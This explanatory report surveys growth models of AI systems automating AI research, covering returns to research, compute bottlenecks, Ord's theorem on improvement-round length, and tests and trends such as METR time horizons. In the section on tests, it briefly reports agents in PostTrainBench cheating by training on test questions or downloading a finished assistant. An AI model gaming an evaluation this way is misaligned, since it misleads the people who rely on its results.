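| Months since full automation | Pace compared with the start | Software quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 15 | 4.8 | 54 |
| 17 | 9.5 | 320 |
| 18 | 19 | 1,900 |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. The pace of progress doubles in nine and a half months, then doubles again in less than five. If a government began an 18-month response on the day of full automation, more than half of the doublings in software quality over that period would happen in the last six months.

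At 19 months, the formula gives infinite speed, which is impossible. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally, and suggests that the result shows where some factor missing from the model must take over. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching effective limits. This range is a guess, but if it is right, those limits would not prevent a tenfold speed-up, which requires software to become about 370 times better.

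The λ value of 1.40 is a more serious weakness. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make research go 2.6 times as fast, which makes little sense if researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the data determine the ratio λ/β more precisely than either exponent.

Even if they do, the speed of the acceleration would remain uncertain, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With *r* still at 1.39, a tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

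The example may also be too cautious, because it starts at today's pace and ignores the sudden growth in the workforce that full automation could bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens equal a day of human research, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

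A sudden increase of this kind could bring a short burst of very fast progress even if *r* were well below 1, too low for the loop to keep accelerating. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so *r* is 0.5, and full automation multiplies research labour by 100. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, then gradually slows, returning to today's pace after about a year. By then, software has improved a hundredfold, which would have taken two and a half years at today's pace.

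### Why the estimates of *r* could be wrong

The strongest reason to think estimates of *r* are too high is that compute grew quickly during the years they cover. Some software improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, the basic design of today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers have a lot of compute than when they have little. Researchers may therefore have credited software with progress that needed more chips, and *r* would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

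*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, after which the company needs more compute to make further progress. However, the paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, automated researchers might look for and find methods that make better use of it.

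Other problems could make the estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways for a model to use tools. The standard model also treats capability as if it were extra staff, but a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Company figures omit academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and so raise the estimate of *r*.

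The result also depends heavily on the estimated rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 2.5-fold for the main training run at frontier scale to tenfold for the whole development process. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for the growth of research effort at OpenAI, a 2.5-fold gain implies an *r* of 0.8 and a tenfold gain implies 2.0. The choice of measure alone can therefore change the forecast from a fading feedback loop to an explosive one.

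### Compute for experiments

The model assumes that research needs only labour, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, most of them may have nothing to run their experiments on.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, and the condition for acceleration is still *r* > 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however much labour is available. Growth could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that implausible, because human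 researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

If σ is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but whether progress fades depends on *r* multiplied by labour's share of research. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so progress would fade in all three fields.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They examined how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies shift strongly towards compute as it becomes cheaper, compute and labour are good substitutes.

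They fitted two versions of the model. The first uses labour and raw compute as inputs and gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute. The second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though compute has become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

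The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The result does not depend on the exact fraction, but it would be affected if the fraction changed over time. They warn that their assumption could badly distort the version based on large experiments, because it implies that the number of experiments never changed. The other version is also somewhat fragile, since σ stayed above 1 in most of their checks but fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

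The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs. Forethought argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI could keep speeding them up. This argument works if experiments can stay small, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if every useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, better algorithms make experiments and models more efficient by the same proportion, and a company can still run only as many experiments as before.

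Even if compute imposes a ceiling, the ceiling could be high. The table shows the greatest possible speed-up from unlimited AI labour, which is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) if compute stays fixed, labour and compute start with equal weight, and λ is 1.

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 0.83 | about 30 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| close to 0 | 1 (none) |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also gives a maximum speed-up of about 30 times for σ = 0.83. At that pace, a year's progress would still take less than two weeks. Compute therefore prevents a sharp acceleration only if σ is well below 1, and the available estimates are too imprecise to show whether it is.

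### Data

AI systems also need training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. People may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this problem by letting models attempt a task, checking the answers automatically and training the models on the results. Much AI research suits this method, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology, by contrast, often requires slow and expensive physical experiments.

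Cunningham and colleagues conclude that an acceleration could be narrow, because the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help find better algorithms. These could improve rapidly while abilities that matter more to the wider economy lag behind. They expect a narrow acceleration to come before a broad one. A narrow acceleration would give hospitals and most other employers more time to adapt, but it might give computer security experts very little, because software is one of the fields where automatic checking works best.

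Some progress that looks like better algorithms may come from better data. If so, part of it could be hard to repeat, since a company benefits from filtering out poor training text only once. But AI systems can design new exercises and check solutions, so the importance of data does not by itself mean that people must stay involved.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The standard model starts when AI research is fully automated. Until then, the tasks people still do limit the speed of the whole project (Amdahl's law). A partial speed-up can also stall if AI improves only some parts of the technology.

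Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two processes, where total compute is the sum of the compute each one uses and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls until AI can work on the other process too. The temporary speedup could look like the start of an intelligence explosion to anyone tracking a single score.

Software research may not need to be fully automated, however, if progress in other fields feeds back into it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others. For instance, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

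Two feedback loops can together make growth accelerate, even if growth would fade with either one alone. In a simplified example, suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software improve 0.6% faster and hardware 0.5% faster, while a 1% improvement in hardware makes hardware improve 0.6% faster and software 0.5% faster. Growth in either field would fade if the other stood still, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each then improves 1.1% faster, and growth accelerates because 1.1 is above 1.

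In a simulation based on AI trends, Davidson and colleagues found that growth became infinite within six years if AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Tasks that remained hard to automate did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough, but there is little evidence on whether real automation will advance that fast. Growth accelerates more slowly in this simulation than in the 17-month example because hardware and the wider economy take time to respond. Governments would have more time, but restricting software research alone might not stop the acceleration.

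### Limits on parallel work

In the standard model, a company can also speed up research as much as it likes by adding enough researchers at once. Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers gains the equivalent of 20 million. With λ = 1.40, its progress immediately becomes about 400,000 times as fast. Even with λ = 0.5, it becomes 100 times as fast. Economists have tested such models mainly on economies that grow by a few percent a year, so there is little reason to trust their predictions for an increase this large.

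Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes correcting growth models to account for limits on doing research in parallel. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes even if it hired every engineer in the world, because people have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Trammell limits effective research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, such as a system that coordinates a team of AI agents.

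What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

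Copies of an AI system doing research have some advantages over human researchers. They start with the same knowledge, need no training period and can share code and records immediately. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Some evidence suggests that current agents run out of useful ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The results come from one task and current systems, so they cannot show where the limit will be for better agents.

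Trammell proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time and observing when extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit is moving. Ord makes a related objection to continuous models because each round of the improvement loop takes time.

### How close current systems are

The standard model describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. It requires

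*r* × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and extra effort produces better software. The condition is met, and progress accelerates, if a gain leads to a larger gain after one pass through this loop.

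The paper sets *r* at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. On this scale, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

The paper then estimates the actual gain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the threshold, which would have required research effort to rise about twelvefold.

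The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. That gain is for tasks that people do, and research effort rises less than fourfold because it also depends on compute.

But 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold productivity gain had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, slightly above the threshold. The average covers more than a year, so it could stay below the threshold even if the loop had become self-sustaining during that time.

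The threshold also depends on the uncertain value of *r*:

| *r* | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.4 | 11% |
| 1.9 | 8% |

If *r* is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. The conclusion that current systems fall short therefore depends on a cautious but reasonable value of *r* and a generous estimate of how much AI helps.

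Progress can still speed up below the threshold, because AI companies are adding chips and staff, and better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more. The calculation shows only that the loop would not yet keep accelerating without those additions. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

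In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calculation a very loose first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share that goes to running agents for research, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

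## How the length of each improvement round limits growth

The standard growth equation treats self-improvement as continuous, so every small gain in software immediately speeds up research. In practice, someone has to test an idea, train a model with it and check the result before the better model can do any research. Ord (August 2026) examines how these delays change the forecast. The result depends on the generation time, which is the length of each improvement round, and above all on how far it can shrink.

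### Infinity in four years

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives an early mathematical model of the loop. Ord's simplified version is the same as Chalmers's speed explosion, in which computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. On a graph, speed climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at year four (a vertical asymptote).

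Solomonoff's own version is slower, because people have to buy the AI researchers out of a fixed yearly budget. The price of computing initially halves every four years. If one year's budget at the start buys a tenth of the computing power needed to match all the world's computer scientists, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. With ten times that budget, they take between four and five years, and with a tenth of the original budget, about 21. A hundredfold difference in spending therefore changes the time by a factor of only about five.

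Solomonoff did not expect growth to reach infinity, and guessed that the research community would become at least 100 times larger in those 11 years. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, defends models with an asymptote because they can fit the years before the asymptote well and signal that some abrupt change is coming.

The warning could be hard to see in the data. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that people add to knowledge at a constant rate, that computers add more as they get faster, and that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. Suppose speed doubles every two years before computers contribute much. Almost six years before the asymptote, the date when speed in the model becomes infinite, computers would be only 16% ahead of the old trend. They would be 58% ahead three years before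 it, and about ten times ahead three and a half months before it. The programmer Hal Finney, quoted in Hanson (1999), objected to this kind of model because he thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. Diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating many machines would slow its growth, and the standard model now allows for both.

### Compounding without pause

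Continuous equations also assume that gains compound without pause. This assumption makes little difference to ordinary growth, just as daily interest earns savers little more than monthly interest, but it makes an enormous difference to explosive growth. In the table, capability starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 per year. In the middle column, the speed of progress is proportional to capability. In the last column, it is proportional to the square of capability, so doubling capability makes progress four times as fast.

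| How often gains feed back into research | Capability after a year (proportional) | Capability after a year (squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2 | 2 |
| Every three months | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Every month | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Continuously | 2.7 | infinite |

Ord compares this to the howl that builds when a microphone stands too close to a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but a round of AI development can last months.

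If every round took a year, capability in the squared case would go from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four years, and pass three million after five. That is much faster than exponential growth, but capability would still be finite at every date. This holds for any fixed round length, however quickly the gain per round increases.

Growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is rare in continuous equations. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that there is an asymptote if progress is proportional to capability raised to any power above 1. Lowering the power from 2 to 1.01 makes the asymptote arrive a hundred times later, but does not remove it. To avoid an asymptote, Moravec had to use special formulas, such as making progress proportional to capability multiplied by roughly its own logarithm. When improvement rounds have a minimum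 length, this kind of growth occurs without a special formula, and Ord considers it the default form of an intelligence explosion.

### Ord's theorem

Ord's theorem covers rounds whose length can change. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A*ₙ the capability gained in it. Capability reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps.
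- The sum Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … grows without limit, so capability has no upper bound.

An unlimited number of improvement rounds can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years. But if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually exceeds any number of years, because the third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and each later group twice the size of the last.

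The theorem can show whether growth has an asymptote, but it reveals little about how fast growth is in the meantime. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first loop, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, *A*, by 2^*A*. This loop has no asymptote, but capability starting at 1 passes 2,000 after 22 months, and three months later it is a number with 620 digits. In the second loop, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is very slightly less, and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This loop has an asymptote about a hundred years away, but capability is still below 3 after two years and only about 70 after fifty. A government would therefore have far more to fear from the first loop, even though it has no asymptote.

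### A minimum round length

A minimum round length can sharply limit growth, as a more realistic example shows. Suppose each round multiplies capability by 1.5, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 12 months, and capability would grow without limit. But if no round can take less than three months, only three fit into the year (6 + 3 + 3), and capability rises by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

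| Month | Capability, no minimum | Capability, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 11.25 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 12 | infinite | 3.4 |
| 24 | – | 17 |

For the first nine months the two histories are identical. After that, the three-month minimum limits growth to about fivefold a year, because only four rounds fit into each year. With a one-month minimum, twelve rounds would fit, and capability would grow about 130-fold a year. Either minimum keeps capability from becoming infinite, but the length chosen greatly changes how fast it grows. A mandatory wait between models could set such a minimum by law.

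However, the gain per round may not stay at 1.5. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, but training and testing a new model still take three months. Researchers can keep finding improvements during that time, so each model could incorporate up to ten times as much progress as before. Growth would still accelerate, but in larger steps, so society couldn't learn from the intermediate systems that smaller steps would have produced.

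### How short rounds could become

The improvement loops that Ord lists range in length from seconds to decades. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Designing a better way to train models takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades.

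Ord doubts that the fastest loops could sustain an explosion by themselves. A scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so an agent that kept redesigning its scaffold around the same model would probably soon run out of improvements. The slower loops could become much shorter, but each probably has a minimum length.

In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, while one to two years passed between frontier models, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training is only part of a round. Before training the model they release, companies run experiments, generate data and train other models that they never release, as Denain and Wu explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Epoch AI notes that companies often announce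 a model weeks or months after training it, although their own staff may start using it sooner.

Fast progress gives companies a reason to shorten training. Suppose a company needs a new model in three months and its training methods double in efficiency every month. If it waits a month and then trains for two months with methods twice as good, it gets the equivalent of four months of training with today's methods, rather than the three it would get by starting now. If efficiency doubled every four and a half months, a more familiar pace, waiting would give it the equivalent of only 2.3 months.

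A self-described rough research note from Forethought estimates how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. It assumes that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. A company can use one more doubling to train an equally good model in half the time, so the pace of the whole loop doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally greater when acceleration is faster. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings, so adding one more would stretch the 17 months to about two years.

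That calculation assumes companies have been shortening their training runs all along. If full automation arrives suddenly, retraining causes a longer delay. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity in five months without retraining, in 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and in 16 months if it takes 100 days. The note concludes that an explosion in under 10 months is unlikely unless training gets shorter beforehand or companies can make large improvements to models without retraining them.

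These results are compatible with Ord's theorem, because neither calculation sets a minimum training time. They suggest that retraining would delay an acceleration by months, which would give a government useful time but little protection. A firm minimum would matter more the longer the acceleration lasted, but nobody has measured it.

### Phases and ceilings

If improvement rounds have a minimum length, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. Before AI does much of the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and the growth rate itself rises. When rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase, but the third could bring larger gains overall.

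How long growth can continue depends on how far AI can improve before it reaches physical limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that software could improve about ten-trillion-fold, measured in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ calculations, and they projected 10²⁹ for training a future model, so matching the brain's efficiency would bring a gain of about 100,000-fold. They guess that better data and better algorithms than the brain's could multiply that gain by a further ten thousand to a trillion.

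Better chips could add a factor of about a million before they reach a physical limit on how little energy ordinary computing can use. Building more chips could add another factor of 100,000, if solar power on Earth supplied the electricity. The estimate for chips is based on known physics, while the software estimate is mostly judgement.

If capability in the worked example means effective compute, these figures imply that software would take roughly 18 years to improve ten-trillion-fold with three-month rounds, and roughly six years with one-month rounds.

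Progress could also stop much earlier. Ord points out that the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible algorithm, and that a system might never get the data it needs to learn some skills. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, AI systems beyond human level would have to produce better training data than any that exists, but this would probably slow them down without stopping them. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Two intelligence explosions that started from different systems could therefore end at very different levels.

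### How the choice of measure matters

All these models treat capability as a single number, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Researchers usually rate chess programs, for example, on the Elo scale, where their progress has been roughly linear. But each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Similarly, each doubling of software efficiency adds about the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so exponential growth in efficiency looks like a straight line on that scale.

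Some changes of measure can remove a vertical asymptote, but switching to a logarithmic scale cannot. If a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of finishing, is then about 69 hours. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.1%, the time horizon rises tenfold to about 690 hours, while the success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 99% to 99.9%. If mistakes disappeared, the time horizon would be infinite, but the success rate would be only 100%.

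An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test. Ord notes that such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that other systems might solve much harder problems. A test scored in percentages can instead understate progress, because scores bunch up near 100% even if systems are improving faster than ever.

People also judge a machine's progress by their own impressions. Sandberg describes an argument by Yudkowsky that observers notice small differences between people but lump together everything less intelligent than humans. A machine that improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to make no progress for years, then move quickly through the human range.

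### What a few months of growth can show

Suppose a reliable measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord shows that even if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would not become infinite at any finite date, although it would be about 310 times its starting level after a year. If growth instead stays at 30% a month, the year's gain is about 18-fold. If it falls back to 20%, then 10%, then zero, the total gain is only about 2.3-fold.

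If the measurements were slightly off and the true growth rates were 12%, 17% and 30%, they would fit an even more extreme curve, one that reaches infinity about six weeks later. Three months of data cannot distinguish between these futures, because whether growth has an asymptote depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that no system has reached. Estimates of the returns to research effort have the same limitation. Ord treats a value above the threshold for acceleration as weak evidence that an explosion is possible, since the value could change as capability rises.

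The recent fall in the doubling time of AI time horizons could mean that rounds have become shorter or that each round brings a larger gain. Only shorter rounds could lead to an asymptote, which is one reason Ord suggests that companies report their generation times.

In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement might set off an intelligence explosion but probably will not. He also points out in his paper that AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion, for instance if AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant.

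## Tests and records of AI doing AI research

Growth models depend on how much current AI systems speed up the work of building new ones, which researchers can only learn by observation. They have tried to estimate this speedup from controlled tests, capability trends and the records of AI companies. Controlled tests allow the cleanest comparisons, but most use small tasks with a clear goal.

### Tasks with a fixed goal

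Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

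The 52-fold speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers have usually removed much of the waste from the code for a large training run, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. Anthropic therefore puts more weight on how models compare with each other and with people. But the comparison with people is incomplete because it leaves out how far a person would get in a week. In METR's similar NanoGPT test, the gains from further work shrank much faster for agents than for people.

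*PostTrainBench* (2026) covers a larger part of AI development, post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small base model, a test to prepare it for, and ten hours on one advanced chip, with no instructions about method. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the assistants that the base models' developers had released, though the developers had far more compute. In one narrow skill, calling software functions, an agent's model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version.

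Some of the agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished assistant instead of making one. Any test with an automatic score can overstate ability in this way.

Even honest work that passes an automatic check may not be good enough to use. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and in two years their scores rose from a few percent to nearly the maximum. But according to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions that recent agents wrote.

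### Open-ended research

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test with a much less definite task. It gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The score's floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and its ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that recovers half of the gap would bring the strong model to 70%.

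Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents' compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour of work. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also worked far longer than the two people, who together put in perhaps 80 hours in a week. The most serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that try hundreds of ideas against one score may find a method that suits that experiment and little else. A company benefits from a method only if it works on the models the company builds.

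Anthropic also tested research judgement, which it considers Claude's weakest ability. It picked 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn in real work sessions from early 2026. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It favoured the model's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

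Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favours the models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know at the time whether they are choosing well, so the models' advice would help only if they could tell the good suggestions from the bad, which itself takes judgement.

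### Trials with human developers

None of these tests shows how much AI speeds up people in their normal work. METR tried to measure this in early 2025 by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen themselves. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new ones finished in 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

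By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. AI helps most with tasks like these, so the trial probably understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

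Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from withholding tasks that suit AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (gives an existing model further training). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

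That is a large gain for one change of model. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the total gain over working without it could be much larger. But the only task in the pilot was making code run faster, which suits AI unusually well.

### Trends in capability

Longer trends can show whether AI systems themselves are improving faster, whatever the cause. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists METR's estimates of the time horizon for several leading models on software tasks:

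| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis, likewise puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because a company that uses 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can easily increase that tenfold, but not once it uses half.

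The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. Few or no people succeeded at some of METR's tasks, so the human times are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If time horizons double every four months, an error of that size equals about five months of progress. METR may also have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time as well, and the analysis could not test for this.

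METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. It estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

This problem affects the Epoch Capabilities Index less because the index combines many tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, including this index and the time horizon. It linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record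 of 174, five points above the previous best. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier pace, and one record is not enough to tell whether the pace has changed.

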